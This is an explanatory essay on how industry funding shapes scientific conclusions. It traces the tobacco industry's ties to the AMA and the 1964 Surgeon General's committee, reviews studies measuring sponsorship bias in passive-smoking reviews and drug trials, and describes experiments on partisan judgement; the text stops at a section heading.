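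Kessler imposed only minor sanctions on the companies and complained that an appeals court had restricted her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. A 1998 settlement had already required the council to dissolve. Kessler barred the companies from re-creating it and ordered them to publish corrections, but they appealed and delayed, and the corrections did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

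### The AMA accepts $10 million

The TIRC's name showed who paid for it. The American Medical Association had no such obvious tie to the tobacco industry, which had been hoping for years to work with it. *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation* (Solberg, 1997) gives the fullest account of what followed. Solberg wrote it for Doctors Ought to Care, an anti-tobacco campaign group, and his argument is sometimes one-sided, but he relies heavily on letters and memos disclosed in lawsuits.

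In September 1959 Little wrote to Bowman Gray, the president of R.J. Reynolds, that the AMA had no group able to direct a research programme and would have to create "a proper body to receive support". He suggested approaching F. J. L. Blasingame, the AMA's executive vice president. By 1960 the AMA's trustees had twice asked its Council on Drugs about a study of smoking, and the council had opposed one both times.

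In the autumn of 1963 the tobacco industry offered the AMA an initial $5 million, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Will Undertake Smoking-Health Study*. That December the AMA's delegates approved a long-range research programme. Its trustees said that "so many gaps exist" in knowledge about smoking and health that the programme was imperative. The AMA put up $500,000 and said it would seek contributions from industry, foundations, health charities and doctors, but did not mention the tobacco offer. Only the AMA and the tobacco industry ever contributed.

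A committee appointed by the Surgeon General was about to report on the same subject, and Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon asked why the AMA had not waited for its report. She said the announcement suited the tobacco industry perfectly, because smokers who believed the question was still open would keep smoking.

The committee published its report on 11 January 1964 and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. In early February the AMA's research foundation announced that six cigarette companies would give it $10 million over five years. *Cigarette Producers Donate $10 Million to AMA Research* (1964), a report in the trade weekly *Tobacco* headed "No Strings Attached", noted that the sum was about ten times the yearly budget of the TIRC, the industry's own research body. The AMA would thus receive about twice as much each year as the TIRC spent.

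The programme already suited the companies, so they had no need to attach conditions to the gift. Its main purpose was to determine which diseases smoking "may" cause or aggravate, and how. The AMA was therefore treating a question as open a few weeks after the government's experts had answered a large part of it. The gift did not look obviously corrupt at the time. Even the American Cancer Society said it was pleased and hoped for a safe cigarette one day, though it added that lung cancer would kill an estimated 41,000 Americans that year.

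On 28 February Blasingame wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which was considering warning labels. He doubted that warnings would do much good, because the hazards of excessive smoking were already "common knowledge", as the Cry Wolf Project's *Letter from Dr. F.J.L. Blasingame, AMA Executive Vice President* quotes him. This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's statement in December, which justified its research by saying that people were still debating cause and effect. His claim also conflicts with a 1962 Gallup survey, in which only 38% of respondents believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

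In May 1964 the AMA sent its members a brochure that explained the danger of falling asleep with a lit cigarette and called the long-term risks "suspected health hazards". It advised readers to smoke if they felt they should, but in moderation. Many ordinary members disliked this position. At the annual meeting in June, 12 of the 72 resolutions from delegates supported the Surgeon General's committee. The leadership satisfied them by accepting that smoking had a "significant relationship" to lung cancer, without calling it a cause.

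### Who received the grants

The AMA appointed five scientists to direct the research. Four had already put their names to the conclusion that the AMA would not endorse, that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Maurice Seevers, John Hickam and Charles LeMaistre had just signed the Surgeon General's report, and Richard Bing had belonged to a government study group that considered the link proven beyond reasonable doubt in 1957. The fifth, Paul Larson, received money from the industry's council and did contract research for American Tobacco.

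At least 247 of the AMA foundation's 795 grants (31%) went to panel members or their institutions. Solberg attributes 69 to Larson alone. LeMaistre reportedly said that his medical school in Dallas received about $2 million. A former AMA staff director, who had left the programme early, recalled that the members "awarded themselves fairly handsome grants".

The 31% figure needs to be compared with how often the panel members' schools won grants from funders whose panels they did not sit on. These were large medical schools with many researchers, so a grant to someone at the University of Michigan was not necessarily a favour to Seevers. Even if the money changed no one's results, it gave several leading departments a reason to want the programme to continue.

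At least a third of the programme's grants went to projects that the industry's council or a tobacco company was also funding. Bing and a later panel member, Paul Kotin, also sat on the council's advisory board.

The sponsors' research directors thought they were getting little science for their money. After hearing the grant holders speak at a meeting in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 1970, they judged that no more than half of the programme was relevant to smoking. Wakeham noted that scientists seemed to qualify for a grant by adding nicotine to whatever they already wanted to study. The companies were under contract, but the fact that they kept paying until 1973 suggests that they valued the programme mainly for something other than its findings.

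Contact between the tobacco companies and the AMA became routine. In January 1968 the companies' senior executives and lawyers met the AMA's leaders and panel members at its Chicago headquarters. In a letter that August, Ira Singer, the panel's secretary, suggested that a Tobacco Institute pamphlet called "The Cigarette Controversy" say that the actual causes of cancer, emphysema and coronary disease "remain obscure". He enclosed the confidential proofs of a forthcoming JAMA editorial. According to the editorial, the panel had seen no new evidence that would substantially alter its 1964 conclusions. Two former members of the Surgeon General's committee, Stanhope Bayne-Jones and Leonard Schuman, had objected to similar language in June because readers would take it to mean that nobody had shown smoking to cause disease.

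The companies added $8 million in 1968, bringing their total to $18 million. When the funding ended in 1973, about $1 million remained unspent. The companies and the AMA agreed to use it for loans and scholarships for medical students, and not to announce the end of the arrangement. The AMA sent proof pages of its final report, *Tobacco and Health*, to the Tobacco Institute before publishing it in 1978. *After 14 Years, AMA Admits the Surgeon General Was Right After All*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, recounts that the AMA thanked the six companies in the report and acknowledged the harms that the government's committee had described 14 years earlier.

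### Research money or votes in Congress

The AMA had been quiet about smoking before it received any of the tobacco companies' $18 million, so the money alone does not explain its silence. In November 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney wrote in JAMA that the evidence implicated smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Two weeks later JAMA printed an editorial saying there were not enough facts to justify an "all-or-none" position.

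Many observers at the time thought the AMA wanted the votes of senators from tobacco states in its fight against Medicare, the plan for public health insurance for older Americans. According to Mother Jones' *1950s*, Morton Levin, a New York state health official, recalled a trustee demanding in a closed session at the AMA's 1960 convention that the association stay silent on smoking, because those senators had threatened to vote against it on Medicare. This is one man's memory of one speech, but the Medicare explanation fits the dates better than the research money does.

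The best evidence that the AMA was concerned about votes in Congress comes from 1971. Ernest Howard, who had succeeded Blasingame, told William Kloepfer of the Tobacco Institute that the research programme had damaged the AMA's image and that the AMA wanted to end it. But Howard was anxious not to displease congressmen from tobacco areas, whose support the AMA needed "urgently". By then, at least, the AMA's leaders saw the money as a burden and were cautious because they needed the votes. This account comes from a memo Kloepfer wrote to his own boss, so he may have made Howard's remarks sound more pointed than they were. Medicare had been law since 1965, so the AMA must have wanted the congressmen's help with something other than fighting Medicare, the reason Solberg gives.

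A third possibility is that some AMA leaders sincerely doubted the evidence. In 1986, long after the grants had ended, Howard testified in a lawsuit that he still had trouble with the word "cause". He asked why only a few per cent of heavy smokers developed lung cancer if cigarettes caused it. Cigarette makers had encouraged the same reasoning from individual patients in the 1940s. But Howard was defending his own record, and under questioning he conceded that saying smoking did not cause the disease was not the whole truth.

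On balance, the AMA's desire for tobacco senators' votes explains its silence better than money does, at least until 1965. Money better explains the AMA's actions, such as promoting a research programme on a largely settled question and helping the Tobacco Institute with its pamphlet. It is much less clear that the grant produced the letter about warning labels. The letter came about three weeks after the grant was announced, but the AMA might have written it anyway to win tobacco senators' support.

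For a formal charge of capture, Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry sought influence, which Little's 1959 letter provides. They would also want evidence that the industry plausibly caused a shift in the AMA's position. That is harder to show because the AMA was already noncommittal. Under the broader definition the case is strong, since the AMA repeatedly served the companies' interests on a question where patients looked to it for guidance. Whatever its motive, the AMA would have sounded equally cautious whether or not cigarettes were deadly, so its caution gave a smoker in 1965 no evidence that they were safe.

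### The committee that the industry helped to choose

The tobacco industry also helped choose the Surgeon General's committee, though the committee's conclusions went against the industry. In June 1961 four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking, and he declined. A year later, after the Royal College's report and an awkward question at a press conference, he approved a plan by the new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, for a committee of experts.

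Terry invited the health organisations, the AMA, several federal agencies and the tobacco industry to propose members. Little attended for the TIRC. The combined list had 155 names, and Terry told each body it could strike out anyone "for whatever reason". They struck out five. Peter Hamill, the doctor who ran the selection for Terry, said the tobacco representatives had struck none. Nobody who had taken a public position on smoking and health could serve. Hamill then picked ten people for their intelligence, independence and willingness to work, deliberately including two whom the industry had first suggested.

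Many people expected a whitewash. A couple in Minnesota wrote to ask how a committee chosen partly from the industry's nominees could be unbiased. David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School objected to the ban on people with known opinions and called the process "a popularity contest". He argued that almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand, so the rule kept out the people who knew most.

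The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles with the help of over 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. It estimated that average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. But it called smoking a habit rather than an addiction.

The committee had to defend its independence. On 4 May 1963 James Hundley, Terry's deputy on the project, told the members to finish at once or let the Public Health Service write the report for them. The chapter on cancer still needed a near-complete rewrite, and the members had not yet agreed on criteria for deciding when a statistical link is causal. They replied that they alone would write the report and that no one, including the White House, would see it before publication. They threatened to all resign that day and tell the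 press why if Hundley refused these terms, and he gave way.

LeMaistre and colleagues base this story on the memories of people who were in the room and had reason to remember it proudly. But Bayne-Jones mentioned it in a 1966 interview, so they did not invent it decades later. The members never found out why Hundley did it or whether Terry knew. No one has shown that the tobacco industry was behind it.

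A difference in character cannot explain much of the contrast between the committee and the AMA, because Seevers, Hickam and LeMaistre served on both bodies. In January 1964 they joined the committee's unanimous finding against cigarettes, and by February they were directing industry-funded research for the AMA. LeMaistre later became the lead author of the book that praises the committee's independence.

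Terry's committee had to answer one question, publish the answer and disband. The government paid its members $50 a day plus expenses. They had no future industry grants to protect, and they could resign in public without losing much. The AMA's panel distributed grants year after year and could always find another gap in knowledge to fund. The AMA also had allies in Congress, a sponsor to satisfy and laboratories that wanted more money. Its leaders wanted to withdraw in 1971 but were afraid to.

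After commenting on the list of names, the industry could still try to influence the committee. It supplied research data, according to Solberg, and the tobacco companies gave the members a long presentation. But the companies did not pay the members, who alone decided what the report said. The health organisations had the same powers as the industry to propose and veto candidates. Each side could therefore keep out the other's known supporters, which is far safer than letting one side choose.

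This design also made the committee's verdict more persuasive. If the American Cancer Society had picked ten known critics of smoking, they would probably have condemned cigarettes even on weak evidence. Ten people who had taken no public position, and to whom the industry had not objected, were much less likely to do so. Their unanimous finding was therefore stronger evidence that smoking was harmful, and the companies could not easily call them biased after praising Terry's fairness.

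The ban on public positions also let the industry influence the committee's staffing. Herman Kraybill of the National Cancer Institute, whom Terry had named executive director, told a reporter in 1962 that the evidence "definitely suggests" tobacco is a health hazard. The industry's lawyers learned of it, and Kraybill had to step down before the first meeting. Terry never replaced him, so Hamill did Kraybill's job as well as his own until July 1963, when he was hospitalized with exhaustion and a neck injury.

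## From 1980: measuring how sponsorship changes conclusions

The companies' letters and memos show what particular people wanted from doctors and scientists, but not how far tobacco money changed the conclusions of scientific papers in general. To estimate that, researchers had to compare many papers by authors with and without ties to the industry. Passive smoking, or breathing in other people's smoke, was a good topic for this comparison. Takeshi Hirayama linked it with lung cancer in 1981, and in 1986 both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded that it causes disease. The companies could no longer argue that smokers were risking only their own health.

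In a 1978 report, the Roper Organization, a polling firm, had already urged the Tobacco Institute to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking does not harm non-smokers. The health researcher Lisa Bero quotes the report in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. By 1995 scientists had published dozens of reviews of the subject and reached flatly contradictory conclusions.

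### 106 reviews of the same question

For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings for English-language reviews published between 1980 and 1995, and found 106. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

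Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors wrote 29 of those. The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the numbers needed to complete the table.

| Authors | "Not harmful" | Other conclusions | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry (31 reviews) | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Not affiliated (75 reviews) | 10 | 65 | 13% |

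Affiliated authors were therefore about 7 times as likely to find no harm (94% ÷ 13%). Barnes and Bero used a different measure, the odds ratio. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 (14.5) for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 (0.154) for the rest, a ratio of about 94. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, Barnes and Bero reported an odds ratio of 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5.

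The BMJ reported that a review by affiliated authors was "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That is impossible, since 13% of reviews by unaffiliated authors found no harm, and 88 times 13% is more than 1,100%. Bero later made a similar mistake about her own study, writing that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times more likely to have industry funding. The table shows that 74% of reviews finding no harm (29 of 39) had affiliated authors, compared with 3% of the other reviews (2 of 67), a ratio of about 25.

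The interval is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the two affiliated reviews that did not find passive smoking harmless. The unadjusted odds ratio would have been 61 with three such reviews and 195 with one. But even the lower limit of 16.4 is a very large difference.

If secondhand smoke is harmful, these reviews show how often affiliated authors clear a dangerous product, a rate that is unknown for most paid experts. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, a recent reassessment, reaffirms that it is harmful, though it also describes the studies as highly inconsistent. Affiliated authors concluded that it was not harmful 94% of the time, compared with 13% for unaffiliated authors. Even if both groups would always have cleared a harmless smoke, a "not harmful" conclusion had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.07 (100 ÷ 93.5) from affiliated authors and 7.5 (100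 ÷ 13.3) from unaffiliated ones. A reader who started at even odds should have been no more than 52% sure of safety after an affiliated review reached that conclusion, but could have been up to 88% sure after an unaffiliated one did.

Few readers could have made this adjustment at the time, because about three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

### Whether the money changed anyone's mind

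A drug company can say its trials come out well because it sponsors good drugs. That explanation doesn't work here because all the reviewers were writing about the same smoke and could read the same studies. But selective funding could still explain the gap if the companies paid scientists who already doubted the danger.

The industry's documents give some support to both possibilities. Notes of a meeting in London in February 1988 describe Philip Morris's plan for teams of scientists in key countries, organised with American lawyers, who would review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive". This sounds like hiring people for a conclusion. But a British American Tobacco memo about a London meeting that year said the consultants should ideally have no previous record on the main issues. Such consultants would not have been known sceptics, although the companies could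 have asked about their views in private.

In at least one case the companies set up a study themselves. They had long argued that Hirayama's result was an illusion, because some wives who said they had never smoked were really smokers, and smokers tend to marry each other. The Japanese Spousal Smoking Study was meant to support this argument. Its named investigators were Japanese, but according to Bero the law firm Covington & Burling managed the project and an industry scientist supervised the research. The consultant Peter Lee published the results in 1995 as sole author. He acknowledged money from "several companies of the tobacco industry" but not the lawyers' role. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, did not know about the article until years later. He had kept the original data and reported that Lee had left out data that did not support the companies' argument, and that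 the full set changed the conclusion.

Barnes and Bero also suspected that the industry was flooding journals with reviews. This could distort the literature without changing anyone's opinion, because a few sceptics who publish often can make a profession look evenly divided. Symposia were useful for this. Of 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993, the industry or its affiliates sponsored six, and none used peer review. Bero and colleagues compared symposium articles with a random sample of journal articles. They found that 41% of the symposium articles were reviews, compared with 10% of the journal articles, and that 46% agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20% in journals. Only 22% of the symposium articles named their source of funding, and a company could then cite them as the views of leading experts.

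### Drugs and medical devices

Tobacco companies were defending an unusually dangerous product, so their record may tell us little about other industries. Medicine offers a much larger comparison. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence on medical trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials, in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence.

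Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's drug or device worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. Both ratios are far below the factor of 7 for passive smoking. One likely reason is that a trial produces a number, whereas someone writing a review can decide how much each study counts.

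In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Bero, the senior author, called the result "definitive evidence" of bias. That is too strong, because she and her colleagues had rated the evidence as moderate for trial results and low for conclusions. Part of the gap may also be due to sponsors' drugs being better.

In surgery the pattern is much less clear. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of the question. Five found that sponsored trials had more positive outcomes, and six did not. Only two of the 11 searched for trials systematically, and neither found this effect. Either sponsorship matters less in surgery, or the studies that found an effect used unrepresentative trials.

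*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* shows the same pattern in more recent trials. Of the trials funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the ratio of the two percentages is only 1.15. Doctors probably cite successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones, which would raise both percentages.

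### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Lundh and colleagues could not explain the gap with the usual checks on quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments and kept track of everyone who dropped out. Sponsored studies did as well as others on these points, and they reported satisfactory blinding more often. In the passive smoking reviews, too, Barnes and Bero found no link between quality and conclusions, although their estimate was so imprecise (an odds ratio of 1.5, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5) that they could easily have missed one. But *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* reports that meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, were methodologically weaker on average when industry supported them.

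A company can pass all of these checks and still bias the result by choosing what to compare its product with. In a hypothetical example, an established painkiller helps 60% of patients at its normal dose and 40% at half that dose, and a company's new drug helps 50%. The new drug is worse than the old one at its normal dose, but if the company tests it against the half dose, the new drug will look ten percentage points better, even in a trial that is flawless in every other way.

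The choice of what to measure matters just as much. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. All but three measured only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, which stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Independent researchers also use surrogates because they are quick and cheap to measure. Only 20 of the 95 articles that disclosed industry funding explained what the sponsor had done, so readers could rarely tell who had chosen the outcomes.

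Tobacco companies made similar choices through the Center for Indoor Air Research, which they founded in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed most of its projects, and 70% of these dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Company executives approved a separate group of projects. Almost two thirds of these concerned secondhand smoke, but most measured how much smoke people were exposed to rather than what it did to them. The industry could use low readings to argue that nobody inhaled enough smoke to be harmed, even though the studies had not tested how much was harmful. For one study, the Tobacco Institute chose where researchers took measurements.

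Critics now make a related accusation about heated tobacco, which companies sell as a less harmful alternative to cigarettes. Tobacco Reporter's *Dutch Anti-Smoking Group Files Criminal Complaint Against PMI, Execs* (2026) describes a complaint that a Dutch anti-smoking foundation filed against Philip Morris International (PMI) on 2 December 2026. The foundation argues that PMI's research highlights the harmful substances that heated tobacco reduces but does not adequately disclose those it increases. PMI's head of scientific research, Gizelle Baker, replied that the company publishes its research and that people who switch take in far fewer harmful substances, but she accepted that nobody yet has long-term evidence about health. Prosecutors had not said whether they would take up the case.

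Finally, a company can decide which results to publish. If it runs 40 sound trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck, it can expect two favourable results. If it publishes only those, readers will see two good trials in favour of the drug and none against. An assessor who scores the quality of those two trials will find nothing wrong with them, because the bias comes from leaving out the other 38.

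Philip Morris had this kind of control over INBIFO, a German laboratory it bought in 1970. The laboratory's coordinator sent the findings to company executives in the United States, who decided whether to release them. According to Bero, they did not release the evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke smokers inhale. The laboratory did publish a study that suggested a link between lung cancer and green tea.

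Once a favourable article is in print, its sponsor can make sure that doctors see it. *Advertising in Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, Alladin and Chow, 2006) notes that drug companies may buy thousands of reprints. It also cites a survey of drug advertisements in ten medical journals, which found that 58% of the original research cited in the advertisements was sponsored by the manufacturer or had an author from the company, compared with 8% of the original research cited in the journals' own articles.

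### Bias on the other side

The tobacco industry had a serious objection to all this. Journals may prefer striking results, so independent studies that found no harm from passive smoking might have gone unpublished. Even honest reviewers who relied on the published studies would then have overestimated the risk.

Bero calls this argument invalid because about 20% of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported results that were not statistically significant. Interviews with investigators also suggested that such results did get published, though about two years later than significant ones. But the 20% figure doesn't rule out severe publication bias. If scientists had completed 50 studies with significant results and 50 without, and journals had published 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, 20% of the published articles would still be non-significant. The interviews are better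 evidence, as long as the investigators remembered the studies they had abandoned.

Another protection is to look beyond journals. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke*, by Allan Hackshaw and colleagues, pooled 39 studies, including ten from books, theses, conference proceedings or an official report. Together, they suggested that passive smoking raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 26%. Lee (1998), in *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, replied that Hackshaw's group had overstated the strength of the evidence, and this time the journal stated that he was a consultant to the tobacco industry. A 26% increase is small enough for moderate biases to matter, unlike the nine- to tenfold risk for smokers themselves. Caution about the size of the risk was therefore reasonable, but concluding that there was no risk was much harder to justify.

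Public health researchers have interests too. The American Cancer Society and a University of California tobacco research programme supported Bero's work on the tobacco industry. *Secret Emails Reveal Sketchy Tactics in California Public Health's Tobacco Ban 'Endgame'* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticises a 2025 study of the first two American cities to ban all tobacco sales. California's public health department, which supports such bans, paid for the study and helped design, analyse and write it. The sample was small, just seven chain stores in two very rich towns during the pandemic, but the researchers still concluded that the results suggested bans were viable. Reason opposes prohibition, so it has a slant too, but readers can judge the sample size without trusting the magazine.

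### Is it a fallacy to discount a study by its funder?

In May 2003 the BMJ published a study by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat, who had used data collected for the American Cancer Society to track deaths among Californians from 1960 to 1998. They concluded that passive smoking had no clear effect. The paper caused an uproar, partly because of an author's links to the tobacco industry.

In *Effect of passive smoking on health*, an editorial in the same issue, Davey Smith (2003) thought Enstrom and Kabat might have overemphasised the negative side of an uncertain result. But he also noted that they had presented their data so that other researchers could combine them with earlier studies. An earlier, industry-funded analysis of the Cancer Society's study would have contributed more events to pooled estimates than any other. Researchers had generally left it out, and the main reason they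 gave was that its results were not reported in a usable form.

In a letter to the BMJ titled *Background must be examined* (McKee, 2003), Martin McKee, the editor of another journal, wrote that a supposedly independent scientist had once misled him and turned out to be a tobacco consultant. Enstrom saw the reaction as an attempt to suppress his work. His *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* cites two sociologists, Sheldon Ungar and Dennis Bray, who had studied the episode and described "efforts to prevent the making of specific scientific claims". Its subtitle refers to Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose rejection of genetics became official doctrine.

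Both men have a point, because readers judge a scientific paper partly on its arguments and partly on trust. If Enstrom and Kabat's data are sound and their calculations correct, the result stands whoever paid for it, and calling it false because of tobacco money is a fallacy. But readers cannot check everything. They take the authors' word, for example, that the published analysis was not the most convenient of several and that nobody dropped awkward cases. This is testimony, and it is reasonable to give less weight to testimony from someone with a stake in the answer. The more of the work the authors let others check, the less their stake should count against them. Yano had the data, so he could challenge Lee's article.

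Checking each of an author's arguments is not always enough, even when all of them are correct. *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986), part of an exchange about another of Lee's papers, observed that biases could distort the passive smoking studies in either direction, but that Lee and his co-authors had mentioned only those that would exaggerate the danger. A reader could have accepted every bias on Lee's list and still come away with the wrong impression. Readers who know who employs an author know what kind of omission to look for. But dismissing the paper would have been a mistake, because its pooled estimate of about a 30% increase in risk fell within Peto and Doll's own range of 20% to 50%.

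Journals and reviewers have handled industry-funded research in different ways. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) announced that the journal would no longer consider research paid for by the tobacco industry, because its association has a duty to prevent disease. That duty is a reason not to work with the industry, but it does not tell readers whether a rejected study was wrong. The Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* includes studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies, then repeats the analysis without them, which did not change the conclusions. Repeating the analysis is usually the better method because it shows readers how much the conclusions depend on the industry's studies, but it works only if enough independent studies remain.

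### Pressure on critics

Companies can also reduce independent criticism. In November 2026 the journal Tobacco Control published a paper led by the Australian epidemiologist Emily Banks, which accuses tobacco companies of intimidating researchers through legal threats, complaints to their employers, online harassment and freedom-of-information requests. Tobacco Reporter's *Researchers Accuse Tobacco Companies of Intimidation Tactics* (2026) describes one of the paper's cases, in which PMI's Danish subsidiary complained to the University of Southern Denmark about Professor Charlotta Pisinger. She had questioned the safety of heated tobacco and vaping products in the media. PMI replied that it respects academics' right to criticise and that scientific claims should be open to scrutiny.

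A complaint can burden a researcher even if the university rejects it. Head Topics' *Tobacco Industry Targets Researchers With Complaints To Silence Critics* reports that Pisinger has to supply extensive documentation and justify her comments each time. Banks said that people had contacted her boss, and her boss's boss, to question her work. Head Topics' *Industria tabacalera y estrategias deliberadas de intimidación a investigadores* reports that she could not always tell who was behind such pressure. Some of it may come from vapers or others who are simply angry.

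Information requests are especially hard to judge. Reason used public records requests to obtain the emails about California's health department, which was ordinary journalism. Philip Morris asked for other scientists' data, sued for it and backed laws that would release it. In 1998 Congress opened the data from federally funded studies to freedom-of-information requests. As Bero points out, the law did not apply to industry-funded research, so a company could demand its critics' data and keep its own private.

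If such pressure works, it also makes sponsorship bias harder to measure. Suppose that 30 of the 65 unaffiliated reviews that did not conclude that passive smoking was harmless had never appeared because their authors wanted to avoid trouble. The share of unaffiliated reviews finding no harm would have risen from 13% to 22% (10 of 45). Affiliated authors would then have looked about 4 times as likely as unaffiliated authors to find no harm, instead of 7 times, even though the affiliated reviews were unchanged.

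## From the 1990s: experiments on why honest experts favour their payers

Published papers rarely show whether industry money changed their authors' minds or went to people who already agreed with the company. An experiment can, because the experimenter decides at random who works for whom, so opposing sides start with much the same opinions on average. Economists and psychologists have run many such experiments since the early 1990s. The results suggest that people often come to believe what suits their side without meaning to deceive anyone.

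### One lawsuit, read from two sides

For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit. Autor (2006) describes the design in a set of lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same pages. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, they had to accept the decision of a judge who had read the same file and awarded $30,560. The students kept a small share of the money in cash.

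Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000 of it. Despite this incentive to be accurate, the guesses differed by side. Across the series of experiments with this case, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged almost twice the drivers' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*).

The 1995 experiment also varied when students learned their side. Half knew before they opened the file. The others read the file, guessed the award and only then learned whom they represented. The gap shrank, as expected, because these students had no side to favour when they guessed. It is more informative that their pairs also settled more often, although they had just as much to gain from holding out. Autor notes that the timing no longer seems to matter once one accounts for what the two parties believed about the case.

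Bias therefore seems to enter mainly while people are reading the evidence. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Someone who has already formed a fair estimate tends to keep it, even after acquiring a reason to prefer another. A scientist who knows the client before seeing the data is like the students who learned their side first. Naming the client in the published paper comes too late to change how the scientist read the data. This is also a good reason to hide authors' names from assessors, as Barnes and Bero did when they scored the reviews of passive smoking.

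Warning people about the bias did not help. Students who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues also ran an experiment with 98 business students, about half of whom had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Among pairs who did this, the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676, compared with $21,783 among the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. The instructions also told motorcyclists that awards are often lower than they expect, and told drivers that awards are often higher, so some students may have just followed the hint. But since a warning alone had not helped, writing the list probably made most of the difference.

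Spamann (2024) cites a 2019 replication by Hippel and Hoeppner of this experiment and an earlier one from 1993, so the basic finding does not depend on a single laboratory.

### Agents who could not return to neutral

Professionals often have to switch roles. A lawyer argues the client's case in public and must then advise the client honestly about whether to settle. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can make this switch when someone pays them to.

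They recruited 112 people and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price, openly taking their side. Then they wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. For this, the agents were told to be as impartial as they could and promised an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the figure given by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' figure was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

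The agents were partly aware of their bias. When Moore and colleagues asked the agents how much their role had changed their valuation, sellers' agents said it had raised the figure by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents said it had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. An expert who claims to have allowed for a conflict of interest may therefore be telling the truth and still have allowed for far too little.

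Some agents received a fixed $9, some received a share of their client's gain, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, and Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to a client influenced the agents more than money did. The sample was too small to support that conclusion. With 56 agents split across three pay schemes and two sides, each group had only about nine, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. It does show that a fixed fee does not guarantee neutrality. In a further experiment with 112 people, every agent received the same $9 regardless of the outcome, and the private valuations still differed by side ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Of these agents, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25%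 were.

In the first of these two experiments, the gap remained significant after the researchers allowed for the clients' valuations, which the agents had seen before writing their own. This suggests that the agents had not simply stuck close to those figures. The researchers attribute the gap to memory. An agent who has just argued for a high price has been thinking of reasons for one, and those reasons come to mind first when someone later asks for a fair price. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from a high or low figure, so having worked for one side may be enough to skew an expert's judgement without motivated reasoning, in which the expert wants a particular answer.

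### Whether professionals do better

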